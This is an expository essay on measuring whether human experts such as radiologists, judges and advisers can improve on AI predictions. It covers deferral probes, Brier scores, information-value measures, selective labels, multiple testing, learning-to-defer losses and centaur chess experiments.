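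The seven groups also allow simple deferral rules. For each group, the hospital can admit everyone, discharge everyone or let the physician decide, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible rules. One of these rules leaves only one group to the physicians and automates 86% of decisions. It admitted 97.4% of the patients who had an adverse outcome. It also admitted 53.6% of those who didn't, compared with 77.0% for the physicians.

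The improvement looks large only in comparison with the physicians. Among all 3,617 patients, admitting everyone with a score above 2 catches 97% of the adverse outcomes and admits 57% of the other patients. The deferral rule is therefore at most slightly better than the score alone. The researchers also evaluated all 2,187 rules on the same 724 patients, so the best ones probably look good partly by chance.

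In another experiment in the X-ray work, people guessed from photographs whether groups of players had succeeded in an escape room, a game in which players solve puzzles to get out. The best-performing group of participants, some of whom had seen labelled examples first, was right 67.3% of the time. A predictor that no regression tree with up to five levels could substantially improve was right 72.2% of the time. The predictor divided the photographs into three sets and treated those within a set alike, and people's guesses still correlated with success within every set. But the trees used only 33 summary features of each photograph, such as the number of people in it, while the participants saw the whole picture.

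### Reworking the chest X-ray result

The X-ray experiment tested eight algorithms from a public competition's leaderboard on 500 films. Eight radiologists had labelled each film. The researchers took the majority vote of five of them as the truth about whether the lung had collapsed, and compared the other three with the algorithms. Over all 500 films, the three radiologists did about as well as the algorithms.

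All eight algorithms answered "collapsed" on 148 of the films, so these films are indistinguishable with α = 0 for the algorithms' yes-or-no answers. Among them, radiologist 1 recognised 84.0% of the collapsed lungs and 42.9% of the healthy ones. The rates were 72.6% and 47.6% for radiologist 2, and 93.4% and 19.0% for radiologist 3. Each radiologist's answers on these films were positively correlated with the truth, while the algorithms' constant answer has a correlation of zero.

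I calculated the remaining figures in this subsection from those published rates, and they do not appear in the paper. The rates fit only one split of the 148 films, 106 with a collapsed lung and 42 without. Radiologist 1 was therefore right on 89 of the 106 and 18 of the 42, or 107 films in total. The algorithms were right on 106 of the 148.

Handing these films to radiologist 1 gains one correct answer, because the radiologist corrects 18 of the algorithms' errors and makes 17 new ones. The standard error of the difference is about six films, so a probe could not reliably detect this gain with 148 films. Detecting it four times out of five would take roughly 40,000 films of the same kind.

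But radiologist 1's answers help identify which films the algorithms got wrong. Of the 113 films that radiologist 1 said showed a collapsed lung, 89 did (79%). Of the 35 that radiologist 1 called healthy, 17 showed a collapsed lung (49%). Without the radiologist's answers, the best forecast for every film is the overall frequency of collapsed lungs, 106/148 or 72%, which has a Brier score of 0.203. Forecasting 79% or 49% depending on the radiologist's answer improves the score to 0.187.

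| | Correct answers (of 148) | Collapsed, if the reader said "collapsed" | Collapsed, if the reader said "healthy" | Brier score, fitted on the same films | Brier score, each film forecast from the other 147 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 106 | 72% | – | 0.203 | 0.206 |
| With radiologist 1 | 107 | 79% | 49% | 0.187 | 0.193 |
| With radiologist 2 | 97 | 78% | 59% | 0.196 | 0.201 |
| With radiologist 3 | 107 | 74% | 47% | 0.196 | 0.203 |

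The fitted scores are a little too good because the frequencies are calculated and tested on the same films. The last column avoids this by forecasting each film from the frequencies in the other 147. Including the radiologist's answer still lowers the score by 0.013 for radiologist 1, 0.005 for radiologist 2 and 0.003 for radiologist 3. A chi-squared test for a relationship between the radiologist's answer and the truth gives a p-value of about 0.0005 for radiologist 1 and about 0.02 for each of the others.

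The deferral probe misses most of this because a radiologist's judgement can add information without being good enough to replace the algorithms' answer. When the algorithms predict a collapsed lung, deferring to the radiologist helps only if fewer than half of the films the radiologist calls healthy show a collapsed lung. For radiologist 1 the share is 49%, so deferring barely helps. For radiologist 2 it is 59%, and deferring loses nine correct answers. But the films radiologist 2 calls healthy are still clearly less likely to show a collapsed lung than those radiologist 2 calls collapsed, and a residual model needs only that difference.

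Switching the deferral probe to the Brier score makes deferral look less worthwhile if the radiologists answer only yes or no. Scored as forecasts of 1 and 0, radiologist 1's answers have a Brier score of 41/148, or 0.277, against 0.203 for the constant forecast, so no hospital would defer on that basis. The radiologist would have to give probabilities, or the hospital would have to learn from past cases how much a "healthy" from this radiologist should change the forecast, as the residual model does.

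Two things could make the gain look larger than it is. Classifiers like these normally compute a probability before giving a yes-or-no answer, and that probability may vary within the 148 films. If an algorithm was less confident about the films that radiologist 1 called healthy, part of the improvement was already available from its own output, and 0.203 is too high a baseline. The experiment also treats a vote by other radiologists as the truth. Radiologist 1 may share reading habits with the voters, so agreeing with them about a doubtful film doesn't necessarily mean being right about the lung.

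### Putting a value on what the human adds

The same answers are worth one film in 148 by one measure and a fall of 0.016 in the Brier score by another. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, define a general measure that covers both. Let R(V) be the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees the information V, knows how often each outcome follows it, and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. The value that the human's answer m adds to the model's output f is then

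R(f and m) − R(f).

They call this the agent-complementary information value. Swapping f and m in the formula gives what the model adds to the human. Unlike a deferral rule, the ideal decision-maker can combine f and m in any way, so the measure is at least as large as the best gain from a deferral rule that sees only f and m. It is zero if the null hypothesis of ExpertTest, conditional on the model's output, is true.

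For radiologist 1 and the 148 films, the value is 0.016 if the payoff is one minus the squared error, and 1/148, or 0.007, if the payoff is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose doctors treat a patient when the probability of a collapsed lung is above some threshold. The radiologist's answer moves the probability from 72% to either 79% or 49%, so it can change the treatment only if the threshold lies between 49% and 79%.

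If a false alarm and a missed collapse are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, only just inside this range. If a false alarm is 1.5 times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 60%. Treating everyone is then as bad as 63 misses, while treating only the patients radiologist 1 calls collapsed is as bad as 53. If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 33%. Treating everyone is then as bad as 42 false alarms and following the radiologist is as bad as 58, so the doctors should ignore the radiologist's answer.

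A hospital may not know the right payoff, so Guo and colleagues suggest checking every threshold between 0 and 1. If one source of information is worth at least as much as another at every threshold, it is worth at least as much in every decision problem. Statisticians call this relation the Blackwell order. Many sources can't be ranked this way. For example, radiologist 1's answers are worth more than radiologist 3's at most thresholds, but at 48% only radiologist 3's are worth anything.

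They also define the value of a single piece of information, such as one particular answer. For radiologist 1, "healthy" is the more valuable answer. It lowers the probability by 23 points, which reduces the expected squared error by 0.053 on each of those 35 films. "Collapsed" raises the probability by 7 points and reduces the error by only 0.005 on each of the other 113. The 35 "healthy" films therefore account for about three quarters of the total gain.

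To estimate the measure, researchers train one algorithm to predict the outcome from f alone and another to predict it from f and m, choose the best action under each prediction and compare the payoffs. Alur and colleagues mention a similar comparison as an alternative to ExpertTest. Comparing models gives the size of the gain, but the result depends on the algorithm. When Guo and colleagues used three algorithms to estimate how much a set of X-ray features was worth compared with having no information, they got 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108. They prove that the error from imperfect decisions is at most twice the calibration error of the fitted probabilities when payoffs range from 0 to 1. Here that bound is between 0.05 and 0.08, not much smaller than the estimates.

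Guo and colleagues also measured what radiologists and algorithms add to each other in detecting heart problems, using a larger set of chest X-rays with about 12,000 films for testing. The outcome came from blood tests, so shared reading habits can't explain agreement with it. A program sorted the radiologists' written reports into positive, negative and uncertain. These categories added information to the predictions of each of the five image models the researchers trained, and each model's predictions added information to the reports.

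The measure can also show which features the model or the human has failed to use. When the task was to tell genuine videos from deepfakes, a detection model's predictions contained about 65% of the available information, and the judgements of 5,524 people recruited online contained about 15%. Knowing whether a face flickered added more to the people's judgements than to the model's predictions. Knowing whether the video showed a person with dark skin added more to the model's predictions, so the model had made less use than the people of whatever this feature indicates. After people saw the model's prediction, their final judgements contained only about 30% of the available information, less than half of what they would have contained if people had copied the model.

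People may therefore fail to use information that an ideal decision-maker could use, and Guo and colleagues tested this. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices before and after seeing an AI system's estimate. Each person saw estimates from one of two about equally accurate systems (average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%). The researchers had given one system two extra features, disguised so that people couldn't interpret them. By the information measure, its estimates were worth about 1.8 times as much to the participants as the other system's. But the participants' errors fell by 6.2 percentage points with one system and 6.0 with the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A clear difference appeared only when the researchers also highlighted the features through which each system added to what people already knew. Errors then fell by 6.9 points with the more informative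 system and 5.3 with the other.

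## When a probe finds a gain: what the gain shows

If a probe beats the model alone on held-out films, the radiologist and an algorithm can together score better than the model. Before the hospital concludes that its model is inefficient relative to her, it should find out why she was able to help, whether the score measures what the hospital cares about, and how many other probes were tried.

### An advantage in information or in processing

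The radiologist may improve on the X-ray model because she has information it lacks, such as how the patient is breathing. She then has an advantage in information. If both have only the film and she makes better use of it, she has an advantage in processing.

The hospital can separate the two sources of gain by restricting her to the shared features. In the earlier example, handing her the bedside films lowered the Brier score by 0.045. The hospital could have her read a random half of all the films without notes or access to the patient, and run the probe separately on each half. If the gain without notes is 0.015, about two thirds of the original gain came from information and the rest from processing. This estimate may overstate the role of information, because a radiologist who is used to having notes may read worse without them even when they contain nothing useful.

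The other method is to give the model the missing input. The hospital records the patient's breathing rate and recent operations, retrains the model with them and runs the probe again. Retraining on new films can improve a model for other reasons, so the hospital should also retrain a copy on the same films without the new inputs. If the gain disappears only when the model has the inputs, the radiologist's advantage came from information the model lacked. If the gain remains even with the inputs, she may process the film better, she may know something else that nobody recorded, or the model may have had too few films to learn what the new inputs mean.

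Some information is hard to record. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests using people's own decisions as a stand-in for what they privately know. This works for measuring how much a person adds in total, but her decisions reflect both her information and how she processes information, so the method can't separate the two.

Radiologists seem to depend on information that AI systems lack. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied whether professional radiologists had this contextual information and whether they saw an AI system's predictions. The contextual information improved their performance, but the predictions did not on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information.

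Researchers can also estimate the split without changing what anyone sees. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large American city. An algorithm recommends whether to release each defendant before trial, and the judge can override it. The aim is to release most defendants while avoiding misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. The researchers divided the judges into high-skill and low-skill groups, then trained a program to predict each group's decisions from only the features the algorithm has, so that it imitates the judges without their private information.

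The high-skill judges did better than their copy and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs, although the two copies performed almost identically. At the same release rate, the high-skill judges had 1.5 percentage points less misconduct than the algorithm (standard error 0.7), and their use of the shared features explained only about 0.2 points of that difference. The likely explanation is private information, but a judge who combined the shared features in a way the program couldn't learn would also beat the copy. Angelova and colleagues call their evidence suggestive.

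Sometimes humans have better information than the algorithm by design. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on child protection, the agency gave its algorithm only a family's history and left current concerns to the caseworkers. The researchers think this division may have contributed to the complementarity they found. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (2025), a study of matching patients, the human participants had more accurate scores for each patient's chance of success than the algorithm did. Part of any gain from deferring to them therefore came from the study's design.

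### Whether private information counts against efficiency

Arbital's definition doesn't limit how a person predicts the system's errors. If the radiologist knows from a patient's breathing that the model's estimate is too low, the model is inefficient relative to her. This reading suits the hospital's decision, since her help is equally valuable whether it comes from what she sees or from what a nurse tells her.

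However, Arbital's argument for expecting efficiency covers only a person's reasoning, not what she observes. The page's comparison is with people who claim to predict share prices "using public information". On this narrower reading, a model can't be at fault for failing to use notes that nobody gave it. The broader reading, which also counts what the person observes, makes inefficiency easy to establish. A colleague who has seen the patient's CT scan, a far more detailed image, can predict nearly every error of the X-ray model, but this isn't evidence that the model handles X-rays badly.

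A model can be inefficient relative to a particular human because she has information it lacks or because she processes the same information better. Only the second counts against the model's reasoning. A gain that remains when the human and the model have the same features is the stronger finding, because it shows a weakness in the model's reasoning as well as inefficiency relative to the human. If the gain disappears when the features are matched, the hospital can still say that its model is inefficient relative to a radiologist with access to the patient, and it can name the input that would help the model most.

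### When experts define the outcome

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 films have a harmless shadow near the diaphragm, which radiologists from one training programme tend to mistake for a collapsed lung. A panel of these radiologists labels all 100 as showing a collapsed lung. The X-ray model, trained on CT diagnoses, classifies them as healthy. The hospital's radiologist attended the same programme and agrees with the panel. A deferral rule trained on the panel's labels will learn to send her the films with the shadow, and the hospital will measure a gain of ten percentage points against those labels. Against the CT diagnoses, the same rule would make 100 new errors.

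The chest X-ray study by Alur and colleagues is open to this objection because it used a majority vote of radiologists as the correct answer. Their emergency-room study is less open to it because its outcomes were events such as deaths.

To rule out habits the radiologist shares with the panel as the source of the gain, the hospital can check a sample of films against CT scans, which don't depend on how anyone reads the films. It could order scans for 50 films chosen at random from those where the deferral rule changes the answer. If the radiologist is right on 40 of them, shared habits can't explain most of the gain. Without such a check, the gain shows only that she can predict where the model will disagree with the panel.

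For some tasks, human judgement is the only outcome available. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of deciding whether a post contains hateful language. If a company wants its model to match what a panel of moderators would decide, a moderator who can predict the panel better than the model has found a real error. The panel has to exclude her, because otherwise she would be predicting her own vote.

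### When past decisions hide the outcome

A court learns whether a defendant misses a hearing only if a judge released the defendant. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*, and it can produce a gain even where the model is right. Suppose a model gives each of 100 defendants a 0.3 probability of misconduct, and 30 of them would commit misconduct if released. A judge who has spoken to them detains 20, of whom 12 would have committed misconduct. Of the 80 she releases, 18 do, which is 22.5%. A residual model trained on the released defendants learns to subtract 0.075 from the prediction. The correction also works on held-out cases, because those include only released defendants too. Applied to all 100, it would lower the average prediction to 0.225, when the correct average is 0.3.

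The judge in this example does have private information about which defendants to detain, but the probe has found a different error from the one that information bears on. The records contain no outcomes for detained defendants.

Angelova and colleagues solved this problem by using the court's almost random assignment of judges to cases. Some judges released just over 70% of defendants and others more than 95%, so outcomes were observed for almost all the defendants assigned to the most lenient judges. The researchers fitted a line to the judges' release and misconduct rates, extended it to a release rate of 100%, and estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate. The judges' misconduct rates were on average 2.4 percentage points higher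 than the algorithm's. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better.

The method relies on extending a line beyond most of the data. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst case for the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. A hospital can more simply confirm the diagnosis for a random sample of patients, whatever the radiologist or model concluded. Otherwise its result applies only to the kinds of patients whose diagnoses someone chose to confirm.

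A similar gap appears when the decision is a choice between actions. A lender that offered a customer one interest rate never learns what the customer would have done at another. Gao and colleagues train their deferral rule with a standard correction that weights each case by one over the probability of the action taken. If loan officers offer the low rate to a quarter of customers of some type, each customer offered that rate counts four times in the estimate of what it would earn.

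The correction fails if officers always offer such customers the same rate, because nobody has observed what happens at a different one. For some settings, Gao and colleagues propose treating this consistency as a sign of expertise. That may be sensible when deploying a system, but doing so in a probe means assuming that the human is right in cases where nobody can check.

### When the decision changes the outcome

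A college adviser who recommends tutoring is trying to change a student's grades, so the grades can't show whether she predicted them well. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied advisers in this position at Georgia State University, using data from a randomised trial. In the trial, 520 students received intensive advising, supported by software that flagged those at risk of dropping out, and 517 received standard advising. After four years, the intensively advised students had grade averages 0.16 points higher. The trial could not show whether the software or the advisers' own knowledge of the students caused the gain.

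The researchers adapted ExpertTest, which swaps answers between similar cases, by replacing the human's prediction with whether any adviser took a particular action with the student that term. Advisers chose from 20 actions, such as recommending a schedule or warning about progress towards the degree. The outcome was either a term grade average of at least 3.5 or enrolment in the next term. After removing students with missing data, the researchers had 424 students and 3,507 meetings. They paired students who were similar when they enrolled.

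They also tested whether a step predicted *worse* outcomes than the swapped data. An adviser who notices that a student is in trouble may help and still see a poor result. With 20 steps and two directions, each outcome needed 40 tests.

Five types of step passed. Developing a degree plan was associated with higher grades. Telling a student to make an appointment, correcting a schedule and warning about progress were each associated with lower grades. Recommending a schedule was associated with staying enrolled. These five types made up 5,615 of the 8,385 steps the advisers took, so the researchers estimate that about two thirds of the steps were potentially "expertly targeted".

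Their definition of that term requires that the step help the student, that the adviser chose it because of information the algorithm didn't have, and that this information is why the step helps this student more than it would help others. The researchers prove that no amount of data on features, actions and outcomes alone can establish this. They construct two causal models that produce the same data, only one of which meets the definition.

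An adviser with no information can pass the test. Suppose she tosses a coin to choose which student in each of 200 matched pairs gets tutoring, and tutoring raises the chance of a good term from 50% to 70%. In about 100 pairs exactly one student has a good term, and in about 70 of those it is the tutored student. If actions and outcomes were unrelated, a result this favourable would occur about once in 25,000 attempts. The test would reject the null hypothesis because tutoring works, even though she did not know whom to tutor.

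Schechtman and colleagues therefore read the advisers' notes. One adviser had arranged a student's classes close together because a health condition made walking difficult. Others had learned of housing problems or pressure from a parent. These notes support the view that advisers used information that is hard to record. But 109 of the 166 reasons the researchers found for asking a student to make an appointment concerned low engagement, such as missed meetings, which a university could easily record. Some recommendations followed a request from the student, and students who ask about next term's classes probably intend to enrol anyway.

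The estimate of two thirds is generous for other reasons too. It counts every use of a step that passed, including schedule recommendations, which most students received by default. The matching also used only what the university knew at enrolment, because the researchers lacked the software's risk scores and didn't use the students' later records. An adviser who looked at last term's grades could therefore appear to have information that no algorithm has.

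A stronger check is to make tutoring independent of the adviser's judgement for some students. She could list the students she would tutor, and the university could then offer tutoring at random. Among students who received none, comparing those on and off her list would show whether she can predict who will struggle. Comparing how much tutoring helps students on and off the list would show whether she can predict who benefits. Where random assignment isn't possible, a hospital can use an outcome that treatment has no time to change, such as a CT scan on the same day as the X-ray.

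### When the developers chose a different loss

Suppose 100 of 1,000 films show a collapsed lung. The model flags 250 films, including 96 of the 100, so it makes 158 errors. The radiologist flags 150 films, including 85 of the 100, and makes 80 errors. Giving her every film raises accuracy by 7.8 percentage points. But if the developers treated a missed collapse as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the model's loss is 234 and hers is 365, so giving her every film raises the loss by more than half.

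The hospital can check this by scoring the probe with the developers' loss as well as its own. If the hospital does prefer accuracy, it should also adjust the model before comparing it with the radiologist. Suppose a higher threshold makes the model flag 150 films, of which 88 show a collapse. The model now makes 74 errors, fewer than she does, so the hospital can get most of the gain without her. If she can still improve the adjusted model, she knows something about individual films. If she can't, the probe found a mismatch between the developers' aims and the hospital's.

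Angelova and colleagues made the same adjustment when they compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that a lenient judge doesn't look unskilled for being lenient. They also weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated social cost, because judges might care more about some kinds than others. With these weights, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same share as before.

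### When somebody tried many probes

A researcher who tests 20 useless deferral rules at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one apparent success, if the tests are independent. In the earlier example with 1,000 held-out questions, the standard error of the gain was 0.47 percentage points. The best of 20 useless rules with that standard error would, on average, show a gain of about 0.9 points, nearly as much as the true gain of one point.

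The simplest safeguard is to choose the best rule on one set of cases and measure its gain on unused cases. If there are too few cases to split, the researcher can report how many probes she ran and correct for that number. Schechtman and colleagues used a common correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. With 40 tests, it multiplies the smallest p-value by 40, the second smallest by 20, and so on.

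The correction was applied separately to each of four sets of 40 tests, and the five steps that passed had corrected p-values between 0.040 and 0.050. These values are consistent with a test using 1,000 shuffles, which can't give a p-value below 1/1,001, or 0.040 after multiplying by 40. If all 160 tests were corrected together, none of the five would pass, although 1,000 shuffles are too few to rule out that they would pass with more.

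Testing many people creates the same problem as testing many rules. With 62 judges, a few will beat the algorithm by luck. Angelova and colleagues adjusted for this when they estimated that 10% of judges outperform it, but the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so the true share could be close to zero. The estimate fell to 5% against a stronger algorithm trained on the same features. Their high-skill group is also broad because it includes every judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%.

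Splitting each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half gives better evidence that the judges differ in skill. Among 54 judges with at least 100 cases in each half, a judge whose predicted misconduct rate was one point above the algorithm's in the earlier half was on average 0.69 points above it in the later half (standard error 0.27). A hospital that runs a probe on each of 60 radiologists should expect about three successes at the 5% level even if none can improve on the model. It can test the radiologists who succeeded again on new films.

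## When a probe finds no gain: whether the learner missed one

Suppose the hospital runs the deferral probe on its X-ray model, and the trained rule does no better than the model alone on held-out films. The hospital would like to conclude that the model is efficient relative to its radiologist. The null result supports that conclusion only together with several other premises:

1. *Class.* If the radiologist can predict some of the model's errors, at least one of the rules that the probe can produce beats the model alone.
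2. *Training.* If such a rule exists, the training algorithm finds it or one nearly as good.
3. *Sample.* If the algorithm finds such a rule, the held-out films show its gain.
4. *Human.* The radiologist's recorded answers reflect what she can do.
5. *Cases.* The films in the probe are like those on which the hospital will use the model.
6. *Result.* The held-out films show no gain.

If all six are true, she can't systematically predict the model's errors. The Class, Training and Sample premises concern only the learner, so the hospital can check them without asking her to read more films. Drawing the same conclusion from a residual model's null result requires the same premises, with corrections in place of deferral rules. The Class premise is easier to satisfy for a residual model because corrections can use knowledge that deferral rules can't, such as the nurse's knowledge that a model's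 estimates are two days too high.

### Whether the class contains a good rule

Many probes use a linear rule, which adds up weighted features and hands the film to the radiologist if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose half of all films are bedside and half upright, and half of each type show a chest drain. Suppose also that the radiologist is right 10 percentage points more often than the model on bedside films with a drain and upright films without one, and 20 points less often on the other two kinds. The best rule hands over the two kinds she reads better than the model, which raises overall accuracy by 5 points. A linear rule can pick out either of these kinds alone but not both without a third, so it gains at most 2.5 points.

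A more flexible class would contain the better rule but would need more training cases, each with a human answer and a confirmed outcome. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, give this need for more data as a reason to use linear rules. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, choose which cases the human should answer so that training needs as few answers as possible. The hospital could choose its training films this way, but it would still have to pick the held-out films at random to get a fair estimate of the gain.

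### Whether training would find the rule

Mozannar and colleagues studied training a linear model and a linear deferral rule together for a yes-or-no question. They proved that even if some such pair makes no errors when the human answers the deferred cases, no fast algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair that does noticeably better than guessing, unless NP = RP. Most computer scientists believe that NP = RP is false. If it were true, fast algorithms using random numbers could solve thousands of apparently intractable problems.

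The proof uses a human who answers "healthy" to every film. The pair then answers "collapsed" only if the rule keeps the film and the model calls it collapsed, so the film has to be on the correct side of two dividing lines. Earlier work had shown that finding two such lines from examples is hard, even when they exist. A fast way to train the pair would also find the lines, so there can't be one.

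A probe freezes the model, which makes the problem easier. If a line can perfectly separate the films that only the radiologist gets right from the films that only the model gets right, linear programming, a standard method, finds one quickly. But a gain of one percentage point usually comes from an imperfect rule, and when every line makes some errors, finding the one with the fewest is also hard in general.

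These results concern the worst case, and real data may be easier. Mozannar and colleagues therefore compared training methods on artificial data, on photographs, and on real X-rays and other data. For the photographs, they simulated a human who always recognised five of the ten classes and guessed on the rest. The table gives the accuracy of the human and model together for five of the methods.

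| Training method | Artificial data with a perfect linear pair | Artificial data without one | Photographs, simulated human | X-rays, pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their new surrogate | 97.9% | 87.9% | 79.5% | 97.6% |
| Cross-entropy surrogate | 89.1% | 82.8% | 78.5% | 96.3% |
| One-versus-all surrogate | 91.8% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 97.8% |
| Separate estimates of each party's errors | 91.8% | 83.6% | 62.1% | 97.8% |
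| Mixture of experts | 99.2% | 77.4% | 55.0% | 97.8% |

The cross-entropy surrogate comes from *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. It is consistent but missed more than a tenth of the accuracy available from the perfect pair. Mozannar and colleagues write that all earlier approaches failed on data of this kind, yet Madras and colleagues' mixture-of-experts loss scored highest of the five methods in the first column and lowest in the next two. A hospital that tries only one training method could therefore find no gain because of the method it chose. On the X-rays, the methods differed by up to 1.5 points, more than the one-point gain in the earlier example, although some of that difference may be chance because the test set had only about 800 films.

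The cross-entropy surrogate fails because it penalises the network for giving a low share to the correct answer, even on a film that it defers. Suppose the radiologist reads a film correctly, and the network gives a share of 0.98 to deferring and 0.01 to the correct answer. Deferring is the right decision, but the loss is −log 0.01 − log 0.98, or about 4.6. With a share of 0.5 for each, the loss would be about 1.4. Training therefore pushes the network to learn the right answers even for films that the radiologist will read. A large network may do this with few extra errors on other films, but a linear model can often fit those films only by getting others wrong.

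The new surrogate is

−2 × log(q_y + [m = y] × q_D),

where q_y is the share for the correct answer, q_D is the share for deferring, and the bracket is 1 if the human was right. In the example, the loss is about 0.02 with shares of 0.98 and 0.01, and zero with 0.5 each. The network can either learn the answer or defer, with no penalty for choosing one over the other.

Mozannar and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for the linear pair with the fewest errors on the training data. On one artificial dataset with 1,000 cases and no perfect pair, the best possible error rate was 7.5%. The exact search reached 11.2% on new cases, the new surrogate 17.8% and the best earlier method 21.4%. Most of the gap between the earlier method and the best possible rate was therefore due to training. The exact search probably fell short because it had only 1,000 training cases, and the pair with the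 fewest errors on those may not be the best on new cases.

The mathematical guarantee for the exact search doesn't help decide how many cases are enough. With 30 features, coefficients no larger than 1, a human who is wrong 20% of the time and 95% confidence, it takes about 1.5 billion cases to ensure that the error on new cases is within one percentage point of the training error. The hospital can learn more by training on a quarter, a half and all of its cases. If the gain on held-out films is still rising, the null result may only mean there were too few training cases.

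### Surrogates designed not to miss a perfect rule

A surrogate is *realizable-consistent* for a class if minimising it finds a perfect rule whenever the class contains one. Mozannar and colleagues proved that their surrogate is realizable-consistent, but couldn't determine whether it was also consistent in the older sense, which applies even when no rule is perfect but assumes an unrestricted class. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is, and described a family of surrogates with both properties.

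Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended this work to several experts and to frozen models. They treat the frozen model as one more expert, and the rule gives each expert a score and picks the highest. With one human and one model, a surrogate from their family is

[model wrong] × log(1 + e^(s − t)) + [human wrong] × log(1 + e^(t − s)),

where s is the model's score and t the human's. If only the model is wrong, the loss falls as the human's score rises above the model's. They prove that this surrogate is realizable-consistent for linear rules and many neural networks. Mao's thesis had proved this for frozen models only when the cost of each expert was constant, which doesn't cover a radiologist who gets some films right and others wrong.

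With more than two experts, the guarantee holds only if at most one of them is right on any case. Three radiologists and a model would rarely meet this condition, because most films are easy enough for several of them to read correctly. In the experiments with a frozen set of experts, each simulated expert was right only on its own set of classes, so the condition held by design.

On artificial data where a perfect solution exists, the 2025 surrogates for training a model and rule together came close to 100% accuracy, while the older ones didn't. On four standard image datasets, they did about as well as the older ones. On one of these, made up of photographs of house numbers, the model handled 27% of cases with a 2025 surrogate and accuracy was 96.1%. With an older surrogate, the model handled 79% and accuracy was 95.8%. The share of cases that a rule hands over is therefore a poor guide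 to how much the human contributes.

Probes don't usually look for a perfect rule. In the example with 10,000 questions, the best rule still gets 9% of them wrong, so realizable consistency doesn't guarantee that training would find it. The other guarantees in the 2024 paper cover imperfect rules in a restricted class, but they include an extra term that can be large when no single rule in the class is best on every case. These newer surrogates make the Training premise more plausible, but the hospital still has to check it.

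### A chess team and its selectors

From 2005 to 2008, a series of "freestyle" chess tournaments allowed people to enter together with a chess program. These pairs, known as centaurs, consistently took first place, even though the programs were already stronger than any human. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) tested a simplified centaur made of two programs. Maia, which was trained on human games to imitate people, stood in for the human and played at the level of a strong amateur. The machine was Leela, which learned only by playing against itself. Neither program looked ahead.

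When Maia and Leela proposed different moves, a selector chose which one the team played. Each team played 1,000 games against a third program, Stockfish, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong.

| Who chose the moves | Information available to the selector | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | – | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | – | 0.40 |
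| Chess expert | Both proposed moves and its own evaluation of them | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Trained selector | The position only | 0.54 |
| Oracle | The opponent's and the team's future moves | 0.80 |

The chess expert was a strong version of Stockfish. At its strongest setting it would have scored 0.94 by playing its own moves, but it scored only about 0.50 as a selector. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest this is probably because it evaluates each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, when Maia and Leela will. The trained selector had less chess knowledge but had learned which player to trust in which positions. At each disagreement during training, the researchers had the team finish the game once from each proposed move and trained the selector on the two results.

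They also tested whether simpler selectors could do this. They described each position with 15 features that chess players would understand, such as the number of legal moves and the value of the remaining pieces. A deep network that used these features to imitate the trained selector scored 0.47, still above Maia's 0.40. A logistic regression, which can only weigh the features and add them up, chose the same player every time and gained nothing. The researchers also trained the two selectors differently, so the class of rules may not be the only reason for the difference in results. Still, a probe that used only the logistic regression would have found no gain for a team that could gain at least 0.07.

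Shoresh and Loewenstein then made Leela stronger in three steps, keeping Maia the same and strengthening the opponent so that Leela alone still scored about 0.5. At the first step, the trained selector and the chess expert both still outperformed Leela alone. At the next two steps, neither did, but the oracle still outperformed it by a lot.

The null results at the higher levels could mean that Leela was efficient relative to Maia, or that the selectors missed a gain. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that only a few decisions remain where the weaker player can contribute something important, so the training data contain few examples of them. The test may also have been too small. Their comparison of the trained selector with the expert implies a standard error of roughly 0.015 for the difference between two teams over 1,000 games, so a gain of less than about 0.04 would often go undetected.

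### What the oracle knows

The oracle's gain against the strong engine doesn't prove that the selectors missed something, because the oracle uses information that a human player lacks. At each disagreement, it plays both moves out to the end of the game and chooses the one that leads to the better result. In these simulations, the stronger of the two teammates plays the rest of the game, and the opponent's own program supplies the replies. A human player can guess how the opponent will reply but can't run its program in advance. The hospital equivalent would be a selector that could see next week's CT scan before deciding whether to follow the model or the radiologist.

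This knowledge produces a gain even when neither player's move is better. Suppose Maia and Leela each propose a move that wins half the time, depending on replies that nobody at the board could predict. An oracle that tries both moves will find a win whenever at least one of them wins, which happens 75% of the time if the two results are independent. A game offers many such choices, so an oracle could gain a lot even if the players' disagreements were uninformative.

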